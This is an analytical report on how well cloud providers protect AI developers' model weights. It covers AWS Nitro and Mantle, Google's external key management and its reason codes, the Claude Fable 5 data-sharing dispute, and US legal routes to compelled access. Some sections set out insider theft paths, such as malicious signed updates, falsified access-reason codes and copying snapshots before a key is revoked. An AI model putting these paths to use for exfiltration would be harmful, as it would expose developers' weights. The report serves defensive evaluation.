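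In rare cases, this is not enough to find the cause. AWS then works with the customer, at the customer's request, to reproduce the fault on debugging hardware outside production. A developer could load random numbers there in place of the weights, unless the fault depends on the real weights. AWS concedes that this is less convenient than debugging in place. AWS does not appear to have published how often this happens or how much longer such repairs take.

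### The NCC Group review

Most of what the public knows about Nitro comes from AWS. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026), a presentation by an AWS vice president, lists only one outside review. AWS hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to do the review, which ran from the last quarter of 2022 into the first quarter of 2023. NCC published the result in May 2023, according to *Public Report* (Redford, 2023).

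NCC examined seven claims about Nitro hosts in production:

1. The provider's employees have no way to log in to the host.
2. No administrative interface can reach customer content on the host.
3. Employees have no way to reach customer content on the server's own disks or on encrypted network disks.
4. Employees have no way to reach encrypted data as it crosses the network.
5. Using an administrative interface always requires authentication and authorization.
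6. The system always logs such use.
7. Hosts run only tested and signed software from an authorized deployment service, and no employee can put code on a host directly.

NCC concluded that the design fully supported all seven. It found no emergency procedure for bypassing the protections, and it noted that quotas limit how many machines an operator can affect in a given period. It judged that a malicious operator could do about as much harm as a small hardware failure, interrupting a customer's work but not reading the customer's data.

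NCC reviewed the Nitro System's design by interviewing several senior Nitro engineers, including the lead engineer, and reading internal documents that stayed on an AWS system (Redford and Kuan, 2023, *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, the French edition of the report). The reviewers did no hands-on testing and did not examine in depth how AWS had built particular components. The hypervisor, the cards, their firmware and the physical security of the data centers were out of scope. NCC could not vouch for the accuracy of what AWS told it or confirm that the real system matched the design.

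The review is good evidence that AWS had not planned a back door or overlooked an obvious one. It is much weaker evidence about a particular server in 2026, because NCC gave no assurance about later changes, voluntary or forced, to the technology or to AWS's policy.

Two of the limits matter especially for model weights. The third claim covers network disks only if they are encrypted, and customers can still choose unencrypted ones. NCC also excluded a general assessment of the control plane for virtual servers from its review, and an operator might use that control plane to copy a virtual disk without logging in to the host.

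### A proof for part of the hypervisor

In 2026, AWS strengthened the isolation between customers' virtual machines in Nitro by adding the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small program beneath the hypervisor. In *Nitro Isolation Engine*, an announcement to other researchers, Mulligan (2025) explains that the engine controls the translation tables, which determine the physical memory each virtual machine can use. The rest of the hypervisor has to go through the engine and cannot read a customer's memory directly.

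AWS formally verified the engine, meaning its researchers proved mathematically how the program behaves. A proof covers every situation in the model, whereas tests can try only some of the situations a program might meet. The researchers used Isabelle/HOL, software that checks each step of a proof. Their models and proofs grew from about 260,000 lines in December 2025 to about 330,000 in the account Chong, Dockins and colleagues gave at a 2026 conference.

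The researchers proved that the verified operations meet their specification and are free of errors such as reading outside the program's own memory. They also proved that one virtual machine's operations leave another's private data unchanged.

The property most relevant to theft is confidentiality, which can be explained with two runs of the same server. The runs differ only in one customer's private memory, which holds real weights in the first and random numbers in the second. Someone watching from outside that customer's virtual machine should see the same behavior both times, except for information the machine is permitted to release. An observer who can't tell the runs apart has learned nothing about the weights beyond that permitted information.

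In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Saidi writes that the proof assumes the hardware works correctly, as does the compiler, the program that turns the engine's source code into machine instructions. The proof therefore doesn't cover attacks that exploit a flaw in the processor. It also depends on the researchers' model of the system being accurate.

The proof also leaves out some of the engine's functions. The researchers have verified the main operations for creating, running and shutting down virtual machines, and some of the error handling. Chong and colleagues list PCI device management among the parts still to be verified. GPUs are normally PCI devices, so the proof does not yet cover how a virtual machine gets control of a GPU.

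Hardware also limits the engine's usefulness to AI developers. AWS has released it on servers with Graviton5, its own general-purpose processor, and does not appear to have announced it for any other processor. A developer who rents a GPU server with an Intel or AMD processor gets the ordinary Nitro Hypervisor. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the engine's source code and proofs. They could then confirm that the proofs are sound, but would still need a way to tell whether a particular server was running that code.

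### Mantle

Nitro protects a virtual machine from the people who run the host, but whoever rents the virtual machine decides who can log in to it. For a managed service such as Bedrock, the renter is in effect Amazon itself. If the Bedrock team had installed ordinary login tools on its machines, its engineers could have read weights and prompts without needing access to the host.

Mantle closes this gap by leaving out the tools operators would use to log in. According to AWS's December 2025 post *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, Secure Shell (the standard program for remote logins), AWS's own equivalent, and serial consoles, which give text access to a machine even when its network is down, are not available anywhere in Mantle. Staff manage Mantle through automation and restricted interfaces, and AWS can deploy a software update only if it has a valid signature. According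 to AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock*, every Bedrock model now runs on Mantle, whichever of the service's two addresses a customer uses.

The parts of Mantle that handle weights and process prompts also use attestation. A component called NitroTPM signs a record of cryptographic fingerprints of the software a machine has loaded. AWS does not say what Mantle does when the fingerprints are wrong, but the usual response is to withhold the key to the weights.

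Neither customers nor model developers appear to have a way to check Mantle's attestation themselves. They would need the signed record from the machine handling their data, a list of the fingerprints to expect, and a way to find out what the software behind each fingerprint does. A fingerprint alone would show only that the machine was running software AWS had approved. AWS's description of Mantle provides none of these three things. AWS may have given Anthropic or other developers more evidence in private, but neither side has announced it.

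A developer can check much more on a virtual server that it rents directly, because AWS offers the same attestation feature to all customers there. The developer could build a system image without login tools, record its fingerprint, and have a key service release the key that decrypts the weights only to a machine whose signed attestation record contains that fingerprint. This would protect well against a tampered image or a careless administrator at the developer. It would protect less against AWS itself, because AWS designs the hardware that signs the record. Processors that encrypt memory to keep the host's owner from reading it address that risk more directly.

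### Who can still reach the weights

The people who write, approve and sign the software have the most remaining power. A hypervisor update could add the missing command for reading memory. AWS can replace the hypervisor underneath running virtual machines with almost no effect on them, which lets it fix security flaws quickly. But a malicious update could also arrive while the weights were in memory, and the developer would probably not notice.

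Redford and Kuan concluded that AWS's procedures would prevent a malicious operator or Nitro developer from adding unauthorized functions. They based this on the same interviews and documents as the rest of the review. AWS does not appear to have published how many people would have to collude to get a malicious update signed, so outsiders can't estimate the risk as they can for a two-person rule. The NCC review also predates Mantle, which has its own updates and approvers.

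Other services hold the weights before they reach a Nitro host. S3, for example, can decrypt a file that the developer did not encrypt before uploading it, no matter how well AWS has secured the servers that later run the model.

Nitro's restrictions on operator access do not stop a thief who has stolen a customer's credentials. On a virtual server that a developer rents, a thief with the developer's credentials can log in the same way the developer's administrators do. On Bedrock, a customer's credentials are less useful for stealing weights, because customers never have access to the weights. The thief could still use the model at the customer's expense, perhaps to attack somebody else. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) lists the use of stolen business credentials as one kind of misuse that is hard to detect without monitoring traffic. Anthropic's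 wish to monitor that traffic led to a dispute over the value of zero operator access.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. To use either model on Bedrock, customers had to turn on the "provider_data_share" setting, which allowed AWS to keep their prompts and answers for 30 days and share them with Anthropic. Anthropic's terms also required human review. AWS warned in its launch post that the data "will leave AWS's data and security boundary". Six months earlier, it had written that no operator from AWS, the customer or a model provider could access customer data in Mantle.

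Anthropic wanted the data because some attacks become visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping the model will answer one. In *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, Anthropic promised that its employees would see conversations only if they were flagged for potential serious harm or if the customer asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers would read them, with tools that blocked copying and a log that the reviewers could not alter.

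The same document stated that data retained through Bedrock would stay in the customer's AWS environment, which seems to contradict AWS's warning. Securosis, a security research firm, suggested that both could be true if the data stayed in AWS's storage and Anthropic's reviewers and software read it there. In that case, customers could have learned little from the storage promise about who could read their data.

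Securosis argued that Bedrock's whole value had been its neutral position between companies and model developers. InfoQ quoted a user in Germany who called the new condition a deal breaker. It also reported that some healthcare customers were worried. US law requires agreements covering health data, and these customers had signed them with AWS but not necessarily with Anthropic.

Securosis also criticized the way AWS introduced the setting. A single command changed it for an entire account, and anyone holding a key with the right permission could run it before the customer's security team had heard of the feature. AWS published instructions for blocking the setting across an organization only after the launch. Monitoring tools set up to detect ordinary Bedrock events could miss the change because Mantle's events appeared in the logs under a different name.

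The first version of the arrangement lasted three days, until AWS withdrew both models on June 12 at the request of Anthropic, which cited a US export-control directive. AWS's security chief later announced Fable 5's return in the company's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*. By early September, when Fable 5.1 came out, AWS had replaced sharing with a setting under which Amazon's own personnel do the human review, according to AWS (2026).

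This kept prompts away from Anthropic, but it gave the job of reading them to AWS employees, whom zero operator access is supposed to exclude. AWS's pages differ on how much those employees may read. One page limits potential human review to traffic that automated classifiers have flagged, while the page on data retention allows for review of any request. The difference matters because a customer that sends 100,000 prompts a day could have three million in storage at any time.

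Anthropic and the three large cloud providers have since worked on an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which stores the data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. Eligible customers can use the models without any data retention until the end of 2026. After that, AWS plans to let them keep prompts in their own accounts under their own encryption keys, with automated monitoring instead of human review. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported on November 23 that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and answers on their own servers. A Bedrock customer that stored them in its own AWS account would still be keeping them on Amazon's machines.

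None of these changes required anyone to log in to a Mantle server. Mantle must have the readable text of a prompt for the model to answer it, and software that has the text can save a copy, which reviewers can then read in another system. AWS's statement that operators can't log in to Mantle could therefore have been true the whole time.

AWS did ask customers to agree to sharing, and an organization can now prevent all its accounts from agreeing. But the old sharing setting still exists and still satisfies the models' requirement. AWS says it does not share content with model developers "today" and recommends switching to the newer setting. If AWS resumes sharing, a customer that turned on sharing in June and never switched will already have given permission.

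The dispute concerned prompts, and nothing suggests that anyone disclosed weights under the policy. But Mantle also needs the weights in readable form, so a signed update could save a copy of them in the same way. The developer would be relying on its contract to prevent this. According to Wilson, AWS has written its restrictions on operator access into its service terms, so violating them would breach the contract as well as depart from the published design. That gives AWS a strong reason to comply, though a lawsuit would not get the weights back.

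### The nearest designs at Microsoft and Google

Microsoft's Azure Boost and Google's Titanium also move much of the storage and networking work from a server's main processors to separate hardware. But neither company appears to claim that its staff cannot log in to its ordinary hosts. Their published controls mostly limit who gets access, for how long and with whose approval.

| | AWS Nitro and Mantle | Microsoft Azure | Google Cloud |
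|---|---|---|---|
| Routine operator access | Fixed administrative requests, no login | Temporary rights, after approval | Mostly through safe proxies; a few low-level teams can open a session with a colleague's approval |
| Emergencies | No bypass on Nitro hosts, according to NCC | Engineers can skip the customer's approval | Engineers can skip normal approval, but Google logs and reviews it |
| Customer's view of staff access | No log of host administration | Lockbox requests and decisions | Access log, with exclusions |

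If AWS's design works as described, it protects model weights best of the three, because a thief needs to copy the weights only once and Nitro gives operators fewer ways to do that. Google's claim is weaker, but developers can partly check it because Google has published many of its exceptions and shows customers some of the access that takes place. Developers choosing between the two have to weigh that visibility against AWS's stronger claim, which they can't check.

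Anthropic applied the retention rule for Fable 5 on every platform that offered the model, so customers could not have avoided it by moving to another cloud. On Google's platform, the retained data would stay in the customer's Google Cloud environment. On Microsoft's Foundry, customers who had previously arranged for no retention would need a separate Azure subscription to use the model.

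## Keys held outside the provider: Google's External Key Manager

A developer that can't check what happens inside a provider's servers can still choose where to keep its encryption keys. Google's Cloud External Key Manager (Cloud EKM) lets the developer keep a key in a system that Google does not run, which Google's services must contact whenever they need the key. The developer can refuse a request or disconnect the system. This protects stored weights well but does little to protect weights that a server has already loaded.

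### Who holds the key

| Arrangement | Where the key is | Who can decrypt the stored weights |
|---|---|---|
| Provider-managed key | Provider's key systems | The provider's services, and anyone who can misuse them |
| Customer-managed key | Provider's key service | The same, until the customer disables the key |
| Imported key | Provider's key service, with a copy at the customer | The same, until the customer disables the key |
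| Dedicated hardware module | Hardware in the provider's data center that the customer controls | Services that the customer has authorized, and anyone who can misuse them |
| External key | A system run by the customer or its partner | The provider's services, but only when the external system agrees |
| Encryption before upload | Wherever the customer keeps it | The customer, and anyone it gives the key to |

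The term "customer-managed key" can mislead, because the provider stores the key and runs the software that enforces the customer's rules for using it. Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service encryption* describes an option to import a key, which lets the customer generate the key and keep a copy, but Google then has a copy too.

Azure's Managed HSM goes further by giving each customer a separate cluster of hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that use keys without revealing them. According to Microsoft, the customer generates a secret called the security domain and protects it with several keys held offline, and Microsoft can't recover the cluster without it. Microsoft also states that even an operator with physical access to the host can't read the customer's keys. But Azure's storage service still needs permission to use the customer's key, so someone who could alter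 the storage software could obtain the data key, which opens the file, without seeing the customer's key that protects it.

Google is withdrawing an older option that let customers send their own key with each request. Since July 20, 2026, customers have been unable to encrypt virtual machines' disks or snapshots this way, according to Google Cloud's *Deprecation of customer-supplied encryption keys (CSEK) in Compute Engine*. Google will remove the feature from its virtual machine service entirely a year later.

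### How a request works

Take a developer that keeps its weights in Cloud Storage. It first creates a key in its own key manager and gives its Google project permission to use the key. Google stores only the key's address. When a GPU server later loads the weights, Google Cloud's description implies roughly these steps:

1. The server asks Cloud Storage for the file, which Cloud Storage holds as ciphertext together with an encrypted data key.
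2. Cloud Storage sends the encrypted data key to Google's key service, which contacts the external manager. If the customer uses a feature called Key Access Justifications, Google attaches a code that gives the reason for the request.
3. The external manager checks whether the project may use the key and whether the customer's policy allows that reason. It then either refuses or removes the outer layer of encryption from the data key.
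4. The data key comes back inside an inner layer of encryption that only Google's key service can remove. The key service removes it and gives the plaintext data key to Cloud Storage.
5. Cloud Storage decrypts the weights and sends them to the server.

Neither Google nor the operator of the key manager can decrypt the data key without the other, because of the two layers. This matters when a customer buys the manager from a vendor or pays a partner to run it. The weights are never sent to the external manager.

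The external key never reaches Google's systems, as Google emphasizes, but the plaintext data key does in step 4. A thief who has that data key and the ciphertext can decrypt the data.

### What an insider would get

An insider who pulls a disk from a rack gets only ciphertext even with Google's default encryption, so an external key adds little here.

An external key adds much more protection against someone who copies a storage snapshot, a saved copy of a disk at one moment. With a provider-managed key, an insider who could misuse Google's storage systems might get Google's key service to unwrap the data key. With an external key, that request must go to the developer's own system, which can refuse it and keep a log that Google's staff can't edit. Once the developer revokes the key, nobody can create a usable disk from the snapshot, according to Google Cloud's *Protect resources with Cloud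 KMS keys*.

On a running GPU server, the weights are in memory as plaintext, so an insider who can read that memory doesn't need a key. Google Cloud's *Overview of Key Access Justifications* states that the feature governs only the step from data at rest to data in use. Releasing the key only to attested hardware would narrow this gap but requires confidential computing.

Plaintext can also get from a running server back into storage. Suspending a virtual machine saves its state to a disk that Google can't encrypt with a customer's key. Google also can't use a customer's key to encrypt Local SSDs, fast drives that would be convenient for storing a copy of the weights. One of Google's packages for European customers disables both features, according to Google Cloud's *EU Data Boundary with Access Justifications*. But the package still allows Google's standard software inside the virtual machine.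 That software can access unencrypted data and, depending on the settings, may update itself automatically. Customers can build their own machine images without it.

A server can keep running after the developer has revoked the key. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* gives the example of an encrypted disk. When the customer attaches the disk to a virtual server, AWS decrypts the disk's data key and puts it in the Nitro hardware. Revoking the main key then has no immediate effect, because the hardware keeps using the data key until the customer detaches the disk, which could be months later. The next attempt to attach the disk then fails.

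Google's virtual machines also keep running by default after a customer revokes the key to one of their disks. Customers can choose to have the machine shut down instead, but this may take up to seven hours, long enough to copy a one-terabyte file more than 30 times at ten gigabits per second. Google describes the setting as responding when a customer disables or deletes the key in Google's key service, so disconnecting only the external key manager may not trigger the shutdown.

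The few other published times vary by service:

| Event | Documented time |
|---|---|
| Google's key service disables or destroys a key | Up to 3 hours to take effect everywhere |
| Spanner, a Google database, checks whether its key is still valid | About every 5 minutes |
| A Google virtual machine shuts down after revocation, if the customer chose this | Within 7 hours |
| AWS removes the data key for an attached disk | When the customer detaches the disk |
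| Other AWS services discard cached data keys | "Briefly", with no figure |

The first two come from Google Cloud's *Customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK) overview*. The three-hour delay applies to changes made in Google's own key service. If the external manager refuses access, new requests should be blocked at once, since Google contacts the manager each time, but the refusal can't take back a data key that a service already has. Google does not appear to have published how long Cloud Storage keeps these keys.

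A developer that wants its weights off a provider's machines should therefore stop the servers first and then revoke the key. This doesn't help if an insider has already copied the encrypted weights and the data key. Replacing the main key doesn't help either, because Google only re-encrypts the same data key. To change the data key, the developer would have to encrypt the weights again, and the insider could still decrypt the old copy.

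### How far to trust the reason codes

Key Access Justifications lets customers allow some uses of their key and refuse others. A developer protecting weights might want to let its own servers use the key but refuse Google's staff. The table groups the codes from Google Cloud's *Justification reason codes*, and some of the effects it lists are inferences from Google's descriptions.

| Reason given | What it covers | Likely effect of refusing |
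|---|---|---|
| Customer-initiated access | The customer's own accounts and the servers they run | The model can't load |
| Google system operation | Backups, caching, key health checks, managed groups of servers | Backups fail, and managed groups may be unable to add servers |
| "Modified" versions of these two | The same, within seven days of certain Google interventions | The customer's own work may stop for up to a week |
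| Support, maintenance or outage response | Work started by Google's staff | Slower repairs and recovery |
| Security review or legal demand | Investigations and legal process | Google can't use the key for these purposes |
| Customer-authorized workflow servicing | Several kinds of access, when a fault prevents a more precise code | A risk of outages, according to Google |
| Unspecified or not expected | Errors, and services without full support | A risk of outages on those services |

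The "modified" codes appear if a Google administrator has reset the account with full control over the customer's organization, or if Google has used emergency access on something in the same project or folder. Without these codes, an employee who took over that account through a reset could make requests that looked like the customer's own. The developer can block such requests by refusing the modified codes, but this may also lock out its own servers until the seven days are over.

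The workflow-servicing code is a weak point. It can cover access started by the customer, an automated system or Google's support staff, and Google recommends allowing it because blocking it could cause outages. A developer that follows this advice could unknowingly approve a support engineer's request.

The larger problem is that Google writes the codes. When the external manager receives a request labeled "customer-initiated access", it cannot independently verify that the customer initiated it. An engineer using Google's ordinary support tools probably can't choose the label. But someone who could change the software that generates it could label any request as customer-initiated, and the customer's own system would then approve the theft. A thief with the developer's stolen or forged credentials wouldn't need to change the software.

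Google Cloud says its "integrity commitments" cover these controls. These give Google a reason not to lie, but they don't let customers detect a false code. Google Cloud also warns that the codes are similar but not equivalent to those in Access Transparency logs, so customers can't reliably check one against the other.

The number and timing of requests are better evidence than the stated reasons for them. If the developer uses a separate key for its weights and logs every request at its own key manager, it can compare those requests with its records of when servers started. An unexplained request at three in the morning would be suspicious whatever its stated reason. Health checks and backups will also produce some requests, and a patient insider could wait for a busy period. Still, Google can't unwrap a data key without sending a request to the developer's key manager, so this log is harder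 to evade than one that Google writes.

For some regulated customers, only the external key manager enforces the policy on which reasons to accept. In other cases Google's key service enforces it, so Google's software both generates the reason and checks it.

### Gaps in coverage for AI

Cloud EKM covers more services than the reason codes do. Google's list of services that accept external keys includes Cloud Storage, virtual machine disks and Vertex AI. Google says Vertex AI rejects requests when the external key is unavailable.

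Customers can use the reason codes only through Assured Workloads, a product for organizations with strict regulatory requirements. The European package with access justifications costs an extra 5% and allows only external keys. Its supported products include storage, virtual machines and Kubernetes container management, but not Vertex AI. The ordinary EU Data Boundary does include generative AI on Vertex AI, according to Google Cloud's *Supported products by data boundary*.

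A separate list of services that fully support the reason codes adds only one part of the AI platform, Workbench, where data scientists write and run code. For services without full support, Google Cloud tells customers to allow three vague codes or risk outages. This applies even to a service that helps handle a request but stores none of the customer's encrypted data. A developer that wants dependable reason codes for its weights would therefore have to run the model on virtual machines or Kubernetes and manage the serving software itself.

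For virtual machines, the September 2025 version of Google Cloud's *Overview of Key Access Justifications* also exempted Local SSDs, automatic restarts and operations on machine images. The machine image exemption is the most worrying for weights, because a machine image can contain the data on a server's disks.

### Amazon's and Microsoft's versions

Amazon introduced its External Key Store in November 2022. AWS (2022) developed the specification it uses with feedback from Thales, Entrust and other makers of key managers. The customer must supply a proxy, a program that passes requests from AWS to the key manager. As on Google Cloud, two layers of encryption prevent either side from decrypting alone.

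AWS's *External key stores* states that services supporting symmetric customer-managed keys also support external ones. At launch, AWS said this covered more than 100 services. External keys should therefore work for custom models on Bedrock, where customers can already supply a key, though AWS does not name any AI service in its description of the feature. If they do, the external manager could refuse a request even though Bedrock has a standing grant to use the key.

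AWS has no equivalent of Google's reason codes, which are meant to explain why someone needs the data, but customers can apply their own rules to each request. The disadvantage is smaller than it seems, because customers have to take much about Google's codes on trust.

Only external keys let a customer cut AWS off without relying on AWS's own software. AWS calls its standard, imported, dedicated-hardware and external keys "equally secure", which may be fair if the adversary is an outsider trying to break the encryption but is harder to accept if the adversary works for AWS.

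Microsoft launched the newest version, external keys for Managed HSM, in public preview in July 2026. Customers can get access only by asking their Microsoft account team. The preview covers stored data in Azure services that accept customer-managed keys from Managed HSM. Microsoft did not name any AI services in the announcement, so developers using Foundry or Azure Machine Learning would have to check whether their use qualifies. Microsoft adds no surcharge, but the customer pays for the external hardware and any license.

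### Delays, outages and lost keys

The delay from using an external key has little effect on how fast a model responds, because a server typically needs the key when it attaches a disk or opens a file, and then works from memory. But each call to the external manager must succeed within 150 milliseconds or Google counts it as a failure, according to Google Cloud's *Reference architectures for Cloud External Key Manager*. AWS recommends that customers place the manager within a 35-millisecond round trip of the cloud region they use.

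Outages are a bigger concern. If the external manager stops working, GPU servers that have already loaded the weights can usually keep running, for the same reason that revoking the key doesn't stop them. But the developer can't start new servers, so a brief failure during a surge in demand could leave customers waiting. A server that crashes may also be unable to reload the weights.

Google recommends at least two copies of the key manager in separate places, each with at least three machines. For data spread across several regions, it recommends two copies in each of at least two locations, or at least 12 machines. For applications in one region, Google suggests a network connection with 99.9% availability, which still permits almost nine hours of downtime a year. AWS promises 99.999% availability for its standard key store, or about five minutes of downtime a year, but makes no such promise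 for external key stores. Microsoft's guarantee applies only up to the point where Managed HSM contacts the customer's system.

A customer can pay a partner to run the key manager, which saves work but gives the partner the power to cut off access. The customer also needs a support contract with the vendor, because Google's support staff can't repair an external system.

Losing the external key is worse than an outage, because Google and AWS cannot recover the data. Google recommends keeping backups of the key in several physical locations, some of them offline, and setting a delay before deletion takes effect. On AWS, decryption also requires the key material that AWS holds for the inner layer of encryption. If someone deletes that material, even through an administrator's mistake, a backup of the external key can't recover the data.

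All three providers warn customers about these drawbacks, but only AWS and Microsoft advise against external keys in most cases. Google describes an "explicit risk tradeoff" between reliability and data protection, and suggests that customers who can't tolerate an unreliable connection consider keeping their keys in its own service. AWS says that for most customers the added risks to availability and speed will outweigh the "perceived security benefits". Microsoft recommends external keys only where regulations or contracts require them and says their purpose is "not increasing baseline security". The providers have an interest in keeping customers on their own key services, but the drawbacks they describe are real.

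Encrypting an archived model's weights before upload protects them better than an external key does, because the provider never receives the data key. It also avoids the need for a key manager that responds within 150 milliseconds at any hour. External keys make more sense for weights that a developer regularly loads onto new servers, provided the developer can keep the key manager running and accepts that the provider will have the plaintext whenever the model is in use.

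## Government orders served on the provider: Microsoft's testimony to the French Senate

On June 10, 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public purchasing questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs. Schools, town halls and other public bodies in France buy Microsoft's services through a state purchasing agency. The senators asked Carniaux to guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to foreign authorities without the French authorities' agreement. The inquiry's summary, the Sénat's *L’urgence d’agir pour éviter la sortie de route*, quotes his answer as "Non, je ne peux pas le garantir" ("No, I cannot guarantee it"). Carniaux was under oath, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access*. In a longer version of the answer published by Xpert.Digital, a business website, he added that "it has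 never happened before".

In compelled access, a government orders a provider to disclose a customer's data. The controls on rogue employees don't stop this, because the company itself assigns an employee to retrieve the data. Microsoft's lockbox also makes an exception for legal demands, and Google's access log leaves out those that Google is not allowed to disclose.

In May 2026, another French inquiry, in the National Assembly, questioned Microsoft, Google and AWS together. Cyrielle Chatelain, the member drafting the inquiry's report, asked whether the companies must hand over French data once a judge has upheld an American demand (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026). Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, replied that Microsoft contests such demands in court, and offered a fuller answer in writing. Arnaud David of AWS called the question hypothetical. Only Frédéric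 Geraud de Lescazes of Google Cloud said plainly that his company obeys judges in the countries where it operates. Chatelain took the other two answers as a yes, which is the natural reading because a company that has exhausted its appeals can only comply or defy the court.

### From the Ireland case to the CLOUD Act

In December 2013, a federal judge in New York issued a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails in a drug investigation. Microsoft refused to produce the emails, which it stored in Dublin, arguing that an American warrant had no force in Ireland. The government replied that Microsoft's staff could retrieve them without leaving the United States. An appeals court sided with Microsoft in 2016, and the case reached the Supreme Court. Congress changed the law in March 2018, before the Court ruled, and the Court dismissed the case as moot.

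The new law, the CLOUD Act, adopted the government's view. A provider must disclose customer data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether or not the data is in the United States, so its ability to retrieve a file matters more than where the file is stored. In a report for the French Senate, *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques*, Richard (2025) interprets the act as covering data held by American companies' foreign subsidiaries, and even by non-American companies with American customers.

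Suppose American prosecutors suspect a French AI developer of training its model on stolen trade secrets, and the developer keeps the weights in AWS's Paris data centers. The act probably covers them, because it applies to data that customers send to a provider for storage. The prosecutors would need a warrant from a judge, who would have to find probable cause that the weights contain evidence of a crime. De Bilbao told the National Assembly that the crime must be serious, but Richard mentions only a crime under American jurisdiction. Trade-secret theft would probably meet either test.

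AWS could ask the judge to cancel or narrow the warrant. The CLOUD Act created one ground for this, which applies only if the customer is neither American nor resident in the United States and disclosure risks breaking the law of a country that has a CLOUD Act agreement with Washington. The judge then weighs both countries' interests, the importance of the evidence and the penalties the provider might face abroad. Britain and Australia were the first countries to sign such agreements, and France does not appear to have one. AWS could still argue that the warrant was too broad, or appeal to comity, the principle that courts should take other countries' laws into account, but the result would be harder to predict.

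AWS could cite European law to contest a US order. Under the EU's data protection regulation, a foreign court's order to hand over personal data can be recognized only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. Model weights are mostly not personal data, but a separate EU law, the Data Act, requires cloud providers to take measures against foreign governments' access to non-personal data held in the EU. AWS might therefore have to break EU law to obey the US order, and an American judge would decide how much importance to give that conflict.

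### Section 702

Prosecutors use the CLOUD Act to investigate crimes. Intelligence agencies have relied on Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which does not require a crime or a judge's approval of each target. A special court approves the government's general procedures for up to a year. The government can then direct providers to help it collect foreign intelligence on non-Americans it reasonably believes are abroad. FISA counts companies as persons, so a foreign AI developer could be a target. Section 702 is designed for communications, so it is less clear whether the government could use it to copy a stored weights file.

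Cloud companies fall under the section's definition of an "electronic communication service provider", which includes businesses that offer computer storage or processing to the public. In 2024, Congress expanded the definition to include any other service provider with access to equipment that may be used to transmit or store communications, with exceptions for places such as homes, hotels and restaurants. The change could cover companies that only house other people's servers. *The New York Times* linked it to a data center company that had persuaded the court it wasn't covered by the earlier definition.

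Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, but providers must still obey existing orders and directives until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The FISA court renewed its approval of the surveillance program in March 2026, and EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* reports that this approval runs through March 2027. A provider can challenge a directive before the court, but the government can also ask the court to enforce it, and a provider that refuses to comply can be held in contempt. In 2008, after an earlier surveillance law had expired, the court ruled that directives issued under it were still binding.

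Supporters want to revive Section 702 through the annual defense policy bill. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reported that this would avoid a vote in the new Congress, where the incoming Democratic majority would probably demand reforms. On December 4, *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) described the question as unsettled as of November 18. If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target once the current approval runs out. It would have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one, which would be difficult to show for most private AI developers.

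### Secrecy orders

De Bilbao said that Microsoft passes demands on to the customer, and David said that AWS tries to redirect them to the customer. A secrecy order, which forbids the provider to tell the customer about a demand, can prevent both. A judge can issue one in a criminal case if telling the customer might endanger someone, lead to the destruction of evidence or seriously harm the investigation. Microsoft sued the US government over these orders in 2016, saying it had received almost 2,600 of them in 18 months and that about two-thirds had no end date. It dropped the suit in 2017, after the Justice Department told prosecutors that they should normally request orders lasting no more than a year.

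Orders under Section 702 are normally secret. A developer that doesn't know about an order can't challenge it and has no reason to move its weights or revoke a key. The developer depends entirely on the provider to argue its case, and the provider may know little about why the weights matter.

### What the companies' figures show

The companies' witnesses at the National Assembly, who had also sworn to tell the truth, gave these figures:

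| Company | Figure | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | No disclosure of European public bodies' data; one case involving a private company in three years | The company, the data and the number of demands |
| AWS | No disclosure to the US government of data belonging to companies or governments outside the United States | Disclosures of American customers' data |
| Google | FISA demands reported only as a range, from 0 to 500 | The exact number, and how many concerned business customers |

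Geraud de Lescazes added that Google receives nearly 15,000 requests a year in France and answers about 80%. He did not separate cloud customers from people with personal Google accounts, so the figures are of little use for judging the risk to an AI developer.

David told Philippe Latombe, the inquiry's chair, that AWS's reports include demands subject to secrecy requirements. Latombe, who had earlier lost a court challenge to the EU's data-transfer arrangement with the United States, could not see how a company could publish an exact count that included secret demands. He remarked that if the answers were right, the CLOUD Act and FISA served no purpose. The laws could still serve a purpose, because investigators could be getting plenty from consumer email services while getting nothing from AWS's foreign business customers. But he was right that outsiders can't check the count. American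 rules let companies report national security demands only in broad ranges, and the sworn witnesses were staff in France. Geraud de Lescazes said that Google's French teams know nothing more precise than the published range.

The AWS figure also covers less than it seems to. Many of the best-known AI developers are American, so AWS could have handed over their data without making its statement false.

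No public case appears to involve a government ordering a cloud provider to hand over a customer's model weights. Such an order could be secret, but a simpler explanation is that prosecutors who want an American developer's weights can usually serve the developer itself, which knows where the files are and how to run them. The best-known order about AI data also went to the developer. In 2025, a federal judge in a copyright case made OpenAI keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. Going to the cloud provider makes more sense if the developer is abroad, refuses to cooperate or is a suspect who must not find out.

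### Keys the company holds and keys it doesn't

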